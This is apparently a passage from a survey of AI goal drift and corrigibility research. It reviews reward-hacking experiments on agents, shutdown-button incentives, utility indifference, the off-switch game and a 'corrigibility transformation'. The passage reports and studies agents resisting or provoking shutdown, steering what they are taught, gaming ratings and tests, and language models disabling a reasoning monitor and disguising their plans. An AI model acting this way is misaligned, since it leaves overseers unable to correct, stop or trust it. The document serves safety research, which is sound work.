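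Shao and colleagues call this "deployment-time reward hacking" because the agent exploits a shortcut to high ratings while in use. The behaviour is clearly substitution through experience by the barcode-label test, since removing the record removes it. The researchers wrote the misleading histories by hand, so the rates measure how readily the models follow such a history, not how often ordinary work would produce one.

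In a smaller experiment, the history built up through simulated conversations. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. That one well-rated mistake may have caused the change, though a single run with ten questions at each point can't establish how often this happens.

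The researchers also told agents that memories were for reference only and that they had to decide independently. This reduced the average rate of unsafe replies from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent, but the agents still followed the memories in about half the cases.

In other results from the study, agents behaved less safely without necessarily acquiring a new goal. A coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code before it summarised lessons from repairing software, and 54.4 per cent afterwards. When agents wrote tools for one task and reused them in a riskier one, the outcome was unsafe 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Many of the faulty tools are probably mistakes, like a weak shelf built by a robot that has no goal of breaking things.

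### Follow-up tests in 2026

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the rating cases to examine models that train themselves by setting their own problems, mostly in coding, and learning from their attempts to solve them. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model resisted the shortcut. The last column covers training in which a separate language model reviewed the problems, reasoning and results, and its comments went into the instructions for later steps.

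| Original model | Before self-training | After | After, with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

Resistance fell in five of the six models. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 41, which suggests that each case is worth about 2.4 points. If so, resistance changed by only two or three cases in each of the three Coder models. It fell by eight to eleven cases in the other three, which is harder to explain by chance.

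The reviewer raised resistance in those five models, though three of them still resisted less often than before self-training. A fixed safety text in the prompt helped less. It raised the Qwen3-8B model's resistance from 34.1 to 43.9 per cent, while the reviewer raised it to 73.2 per cent. Self-training had not taught these models to seek user ratings, since the problems they trained on involved none. It may have made them more inclined to repeat whatever had counted as success, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

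### Whether training on reward makes an agent want reward

Ring and Orseau's agent and the standard agent in the tampering analysis maximise reward by definition. Everitt and colleagues say they are not studying what goals a trained system acquires. These results therefore apply to trained agents in general only if training on reward must produce an agent that chooses reward over the task when the two conflict.

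The argument in favour is that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 training trips, and on ten of them a loose label lies beside the scanner. A robot that cares about deliveries earns 100 for every part it brings. A robot that cares about reward does the same on 990 trips, but on the other ten it uses the label and gets its 100 sooner. Because later reward is discounted, this robot earns slightly more, so training favours it. Longer and more varied training would provide more such opportunities. An agent that understood where its reward came from could use all of them, including those the designer had missed.

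Animal experiments offer some support. Everitt and colleagues mention 1950s experiments on rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre. The rats pressed a button to stimulate it and even forgot to eat and sleep.

The argument is much weaker if the scanner is secure throughout training. An agent that cares about deliveries then earns the same reward on every trip as one that cares about reward, so reward is only one of several goals that fit the training cases, as the right-hand end of the level was in CoinRun. Which goal the agent learns depends partly on which is easiest to learn. The CoinRun agents chose their actions from images of the game and did not observe reward when choosing, although it changed their networks during training. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

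CoinRun is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem. The agent might have been pursuing reward and wrongly predicted that it would find it at the end of the level. The critic's estimates fit that reading, since they were high near the wall with or without a coin. The actor's behavior fits it less well, because it ran through the wall and away from the positions the critic rated highest. A better experiment would use an agent that can revise its predictions of reward without retraining its policy. Researchers would show it that the coin gives reward and the wall doesn't, then see whether it changes direction.

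The rats had felt the stimulation before they sought more of it. An agent that learns only from the results of its own actions has had no such experience if it has never interfered with its reward signal. This gives designers a reason to keep the signal secure during training, since even an accidental success could reinforce the interference. That precaution offers no protection when an agent plans by predicting the reward it will observe and choosing the actions with the highest total. Such an agent is built to seek reward, and it can work out a form of interference that it has never tried.

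Language models complicate the dispute because ratings can appear in the text they read. The models in Shao and colleagues' tests followed ratings from a history that was not part of their training. High ratings may have been their goal, or they may have treated the ratings as evidence of what the owner wanted. Researchers could test this by telling a model plainly that the owner would prefer a low rating to an unjustified refund. If the model still gave the refund, the second explanation would be much harder to defend.

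## Designs that let people correct an agent's values

A realistic agent protects its utility function even when the function contains a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot's designers forgot to give any weight to people walking in the corridor, and now want to install a corrected function. Slowing down for people makes parts late and has no benefit under the robot's current function. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, even if it knows exactly what its designers meant to write.

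### What a correctable agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. They set four minimum requirements:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
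- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues object to meeting these requirements by penalising bad behaviour, because a penalty leaves the agent's reason for resisting in place. A robot that loses 20 points for lying to the foreman still gains from his ignorance, so it has a reason to look for ways of misleading him that the designers' definition of lying doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent that never has a reason to look for them.

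"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small version of the problem, in which correction means pressing a shutdown button. The agent's utility function should make it stop when someone presses the button and do its normal work until then. It should give the agent no reason to prevent the press or to cause it, and should allow it to build only agents that also obey the button.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed amount *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a day's work is worth 10 to a delivery robot, and the foreman presses the button on half the days. The robot can hide the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or drive alarmingly, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either trick lowers the value of a day's work to 9.

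| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Drive alarmingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

Soares and colleagues prove that whenever such tricks exist, a low enough reward for a button press makes the agent prevent the press, and a high enough one makes the agent cause it. An agent with a high reward might deliberately do harm to frighten people into shutting it down. In this simple model, the remedy is to set the reward to exactly what the agent could have gained if nobody had pressed the button, which is 10 here. That makes the robot indifferent to the button, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions.

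*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the list's condition that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. It also limits the problem to specified circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the situation.

### An agent that steers what it learns

Instead of replacing an agent's utility function, a designer might build an agent that expects to learn its values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that such an agent already has some values while it is learning, and can act on them by influencing what it is taught. It might ask a leading question, or wait to ask until the person answering is tired. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

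His example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. The same numbers fit the delivery robot. Suppose it gives equal probability to two value sets, one in which only brass crates matter and one in which only steel crates do. Before the end of the day it can fetch one brass crate or three steel ones. It can also ask the foreman which kind he wants, and it has inferred from earlier remarks that he would say "brass".

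If the robot asks, it will become certain that brass matters, fetch one crate and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give each value set a probability of one half, so it will fetch three steel crates and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The robot therefore avoids asking. If brass had been easier to fetch than steel, the robot would have given up some utility to ask.

The robot's mistake here is that it can predict the answer without letting the prediction change its beliefs. If it knows that a reliable source will say "brass", it should already believe "brass". This differs from the mistake in an earlier example, where the robot refused to ask about speed and care because it judged future choices by its present values. Here it correctly uses the values it will have after the answer.

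Armstrong turns this into a rule, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. If *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function, then for every action *a* and every fact *h*,

E[P(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*) | *h*).

On average, then, no action can make a value set look more or less likely to be correct. The rule has to hold for each fact *h* because some messages mix facts with values. Suppose the robot doesn't yet know which kind of crate is easier to fetch, and the foreman will say he wants the harder kind. The two value sets remain equally likely on average, so the message would satisfy a rule without *h*. But hearing it lowers the robot's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the robot would rather not hear it.

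An agent that obeys the full rule and scores each possible future by the values it would hold in that future gains nothing by influencing what it is taught. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent, and he suspects the rule may be too strict to be useful.

### Paying the agent for the change

His alternative drops the probabilities. The agent has one utility function *u* until it receives a signal to change to another, *v*. The signal passes through a device that has a minute chance of blocking it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

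*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change is blocked),

plus any constants from earlier changes. The added terms cancel what the agent expects to get under its new values and replace it with what it would have expected under the old ones.

Suppose the robot values steel crates and can fetch three a day. The foreman may switch it to valuing brass crates, of which it can fetch one a day. After the switch its utility is *v* − 1 + 3, where *v* is the number of brass crates it fetches. It expects to fetch one, for a total of 3, the same as if it had kept its old values. If it could fetch five brass crates, its utility would be *v* − 5 + 3, and it would still expect 3. The robot expects neither to gain nor to lose from the switch, so it has no reason to block the signal or to provoke it. After the switch the two extra terms are constants, so the robot pursues brass as single-mindedly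 as it used to pursue steel.

Before the change, the robot acts as though the signal will always fail. Suppose it can either fetch two steel crates today or spend today preparing a trolley that would let it fetch three tomorrow. The robot knows that the foreman will switch it to brass tonight, but it prepares the trolley anyway. By morning it no longer cares about steel, so it doesn't fetch the three crates.

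The method also makes the robot careless about its future values. Even if it knows it will want brass tomorrow, it would burn all the brass in the building to move steel slightly faster, because the compensation makes up for the loss. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference but concedes it may be undesirable.

An indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the mechanism people use to correct it. It might dismantle the signalling device for parts, or build a helper that ignores the signal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says the agent should want to preserve the button and its own ability to switch, while neither preventing nor causing the press. The page calls this an open problem. Even with indifference, people must still decide what *v* should be, which Armstrong considers a much bigger part of the challenge.

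### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal that arrives through a channel the designers have designated, and shutdown counts as one. The construction has three steps:

1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing updates. It then has no reason to take a costly action to prevent one.
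2. Reward each action with the total the agent predicts it would earn under the original goal if it took that action and refused updates. Pay this whether it refuses or accepts.
3. Add a small bonus δ for choosing to accept.

If *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) is the prediction in the second step, the new reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, and *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it doesn't.

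The agent looks only at this immediate reward and gives no weight to later ones. Its foresight is all inside the prediction.

Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the robot. On half of its direct trips, a sensor in the corridor sends a stop signal. The robot can first take a detour to switch off the sensor, but the detour lowers the delivery's value to 9. The last column uses a bonus of 1.

| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
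|---|---|---|
| Goes directly, refuses signals | **10** | 10 |
| Goes directly, accepts signals | 5 | **11** |
| Switches off the sensor, refuses signals | 9 | 9 |
| Switches off the sensor, accepts signals | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the robot ignores the signal to stop. If its designers only removed the option to refuse, it would switch off the sensor, because doing so has an expected value of 9, compared with 5 for leaving it on. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and stops when told to. The bonus rewards the robot for being willing to accept the signal, whether or not one comes, so it gains nothing by triggering one.

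Suppose an agent were guaranteed that its goal would survive every update sent through the designated channels. Hudson defines the goal as corrigible if this guarantee would never change which actions are best. The robot's original goal fails this test, because the guarantee would raise "goes directly, accepts signals" from 5 to 10 and make it one of the best options. A corrigible goal is also interruptible if the chance that an update will cut an action short never changes which actions are best. A corrigible goal is recursively corrigible if it gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

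Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and interruptible. Until somebody requests an update, an agent with this goal performs as well by the original goal's standard as an agent with the original goal would. No other corrigible goal would make the agent perform better by that standard. The proofs require that the original goal assign no value to its own survival. The performance results also assume that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal, so they don't cover situations where rivals can read the agent's code.

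A modified version is recursively corrigible. It subtracts a large penalty for any action that creates an agent whose goal isn't recursively corrigible. However, Hudson assumes a known list of such actions and doesn't say how to compile a complete one.

Armstrong's agent and Hudson's both plan as though no update will take effect. Armstrong compensates the agent when its values change, whereas Hudson scores its actions by a prediction that leaves the change out. Hudson's agent also has a positive reason to accept updates. But it could still disable the channel by accident while doing other work, and a dangerous action may cause damage before anyone can send a signal. Refusing in the first step loses the robot no expected value, and every other way to avoid updates must lose it some. If the robot could switch off the sensor without any loss, it would be indifferent between doing so and leaving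 it on.

### What the experiments show

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds and on language models. In one grid, the agent crossed a tile that had a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal through the designated channel. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown 92 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary actor–critic agents. In 80 per cent of runs, agents that had no way to refuse pushed a button that disabled the tile.

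Another group received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for finishing the task. In theory, these agents should have kept stepping back onto the tile until it sent a signal. None did, and few accepted shutdown at all. Every agent had begun with practice episodes in which it always refused, which may partly explain the ordinary agents' results. In the other grid, where agents picked fruit, a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation. Agents accepted 96 per cent of updates with the large reward and 98 per cent with the transformation.

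The language models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating. Hudson told three models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if they planned to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time if their goal was simply to pass the tests, and 1 per cent of the time if the prompt described the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17 per cent to almost none.

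The models still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases. The transformation keeps the original goal and removes only the resistance to correction, so it is not meant to prevent cheating. The experiment shows that current models can follow a description of a corrigible goal. Hudson expects training on the goal to instil it more firmly, but has not tested this on language models.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

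Work on the shutdown problem usually lets the agent either block or cause its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also considers letting the agent defer to the human. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show when an agent would defer.

In their game, a robot has an action in mind whose value to a human is *U*. The robot doesn't know *U*, but its aim is to make it as high as possible. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. If π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*, the robot's incentive to wait is

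Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A perfectly rational human stops the robot only when *U*, the value of its planned action, is negative, so waiting for the human's decision never does worse than acting. The off switch prevents the robot from doing something that is bad by its own standard.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10. The table shows the robot's incentive to wait for a foreman who never makes mistakes, and for one who gives the wrong answer one time in twenty.

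| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Incentive, perfect foreman | Incentive, fallible foreman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. With the fallible foreman, it turns negative once the robot thinks it is less likely to be wrong than he is, and the robot then bypasses him. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), deference likewise depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's.

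An agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. The danger is false confidence. A robot that is wrongly 99 per cent sure has the same incentives as one that is rightly 99 per cent sure, and people most need the off switch when that confidence is misplaced. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) draws the same contrast more generally. An agent that regards its goal as settled treats human oversight as an obstacle, while one that is uncertain about its goal prefers to defer, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

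Keeping the robot permanently unsure of what the human values could preserve its reason to wait for the human, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so it will have less reason to wait as the evidence justifies more confidence. It may still have some reason to wait even if it knows exactly what the human values, because the human may know a fact that it doesn't.

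The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

Soares and colleagues have a deeper objection to any agent that learns its utility function, including Dewey's. They argue that the agent will resist correction of the fixed rule it learns by. If designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it will be unsure what satisfies people but will not doubt that satisfaction is what counts. It may then investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

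### A fixed core with adjustable layers

Other designs keep a small part of the value structure fixed and let the rest change. Yann LeCun has proposed an agent with a fixed cost module, which scores how bad a situation is, and a trainable critic, which learns to predict those scores. In the delivery robot, the fixed module might register collisions and overheating, and the critic might learn that the corridor is risky at lunchtime. Learning changes the robot's estimates but can't change how the fixed module scores situations. The pole balancer also had a fixed failure signal and learned predictions.

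*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes five layers of goals for agents built on language models. The right-hand column applies them to the delivery robot.

| Layer | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G₀ | Unchangeable safety rules | Never enter the goods lift when somebody is in it |
| G₁ | Founding mission | Supply the workshop |
| G₂ | Owner's goal | Deliver before noon |
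| G₃ | Improvement goal drawn from experience | Waste less time at locked doors |
| G₄ | Current task | Bring this part |

A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent may adopt a new improvement goal without approval if the goal stays within its mission, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a limited budget, and is reversible. The robot could therefore decide to learn the caretaker's timetable, but it would need approval to obtain a key. Changes to the founding mission always need the owner's approval.

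Labeling a rule "unchangeable" doesn't stop a capable agent from changing it. Yang therefore puts enforcement outside the agent, in a system with its own administrator and, for risky uses, its own machine. That system holds the permissions, hidden tests, audit log and shutdown control, and it refuses any request it can't verify. A new version of the agent must pass tests of performance, safety and risk before it replaces the old one, which must remain available. The paper proposes a design and reports no implementation.

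*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers what could stop an agent far more capable than people from evading a constraint. The agent might truly value the constraint, but getting it to do so is the original alignment problem. Its architecture might make evasion impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this for an agent that capable. Or it might lack the ability to evade the constraint, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. The paper adds that the agent might, through its own reasoning, come to endorse correction, though this may only be another way of valuing the constraint.

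Yang's external system relies on the agent being unable to bypass it. This is reasonable for present agents with narrow permissions, but less so as agents become more capable. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that has reason to resist its makers and is stopped only by a lack of means.

If the core is a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will protect it without a lock, but the designers can no longer repair it. Whoever controls an external lock can open it, so designers who expect to find mistakes in G₀ have a reason to prefer the lock, despite its weaknesses.

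### Whether one remedy makes another problem worse

Herd and colleagues argue that designers can't prevent all four kinds of goal change at once, because each remedy makes another problem worse.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the goals in advance | Motivation drift | Representation drift, because learning can't help to interpret the goals |
| Let value spread by association | Much representation drift | Motivation drift and both kinds of hacking |
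| Judge actions by their predicted results, using present goals | Motivation hacking | The amount of computation for each decision |
| Define goals so that a simulation can't satisfy them | Representation hacking | The work of specifying goals, perhaps only slightly |

Learning values by association encourages an agent to hack its reward system, because abstract ideas can acquire value too. Suppose the delivery robot has often found new sources of reward and has come to value "a new source of reward" in itself. When it predicts what would happen if it rewrote its reward system, it rates the outcome as good by its present values, so judging the change by those values no longer stops it from making the change.

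Predicting the results of every action is slow, and it avoids that problem only if the agent's goals stay fixed. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses quick learned estimates to decide what to think about and full predictions to decide what to do. The agent could then explore ideas quickly, but would have to work through the consequences before editing its own code.

The first two rows best support a trade-off, because in them the same process of association both preserves good values and creates bad ones. The last two rows mostly describe added work for the machine or its designers, so they don't show that preventing one kind of change must cause another.

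Dewey's agent and de Blanc's translation method also avoid the choice between rigid goals and free association. Both limit motivation drift while letting learning partly shape how the goal is interpreted. They weaken the claim that the trade-off is strict, but both have limitations of their own, so the practical difficulty remains.

Researchers could test the trade-off directly by training one agent with fixed goals and another whose goals spread by association, then changing what the agents' concepts refer to and measuring both kinds of drift in each agent.

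A designer can also hold the agent's goals fixed and have people repair misreadings as they appear, but the agent then has to recognise a legitimate correction. If the delivery robot accepts updates from "the foreman" and identifies him by his orange jacket, it would accept updates from a visitor who borrows the jacket and reject them from the foreman if he wears a blue one. Herd and colleagues warn that people might exploit such definitions to gain control of an agent. Accepting only messages signed with a secret key would make the robot less dependent on its learned concept of a foreman, but anyone who obtained the key could change its goals. Hudson raises a similar concern about corrigible agents in general, that people who can repair a bad goal can also replace a good one with a goal that serves only themselves.
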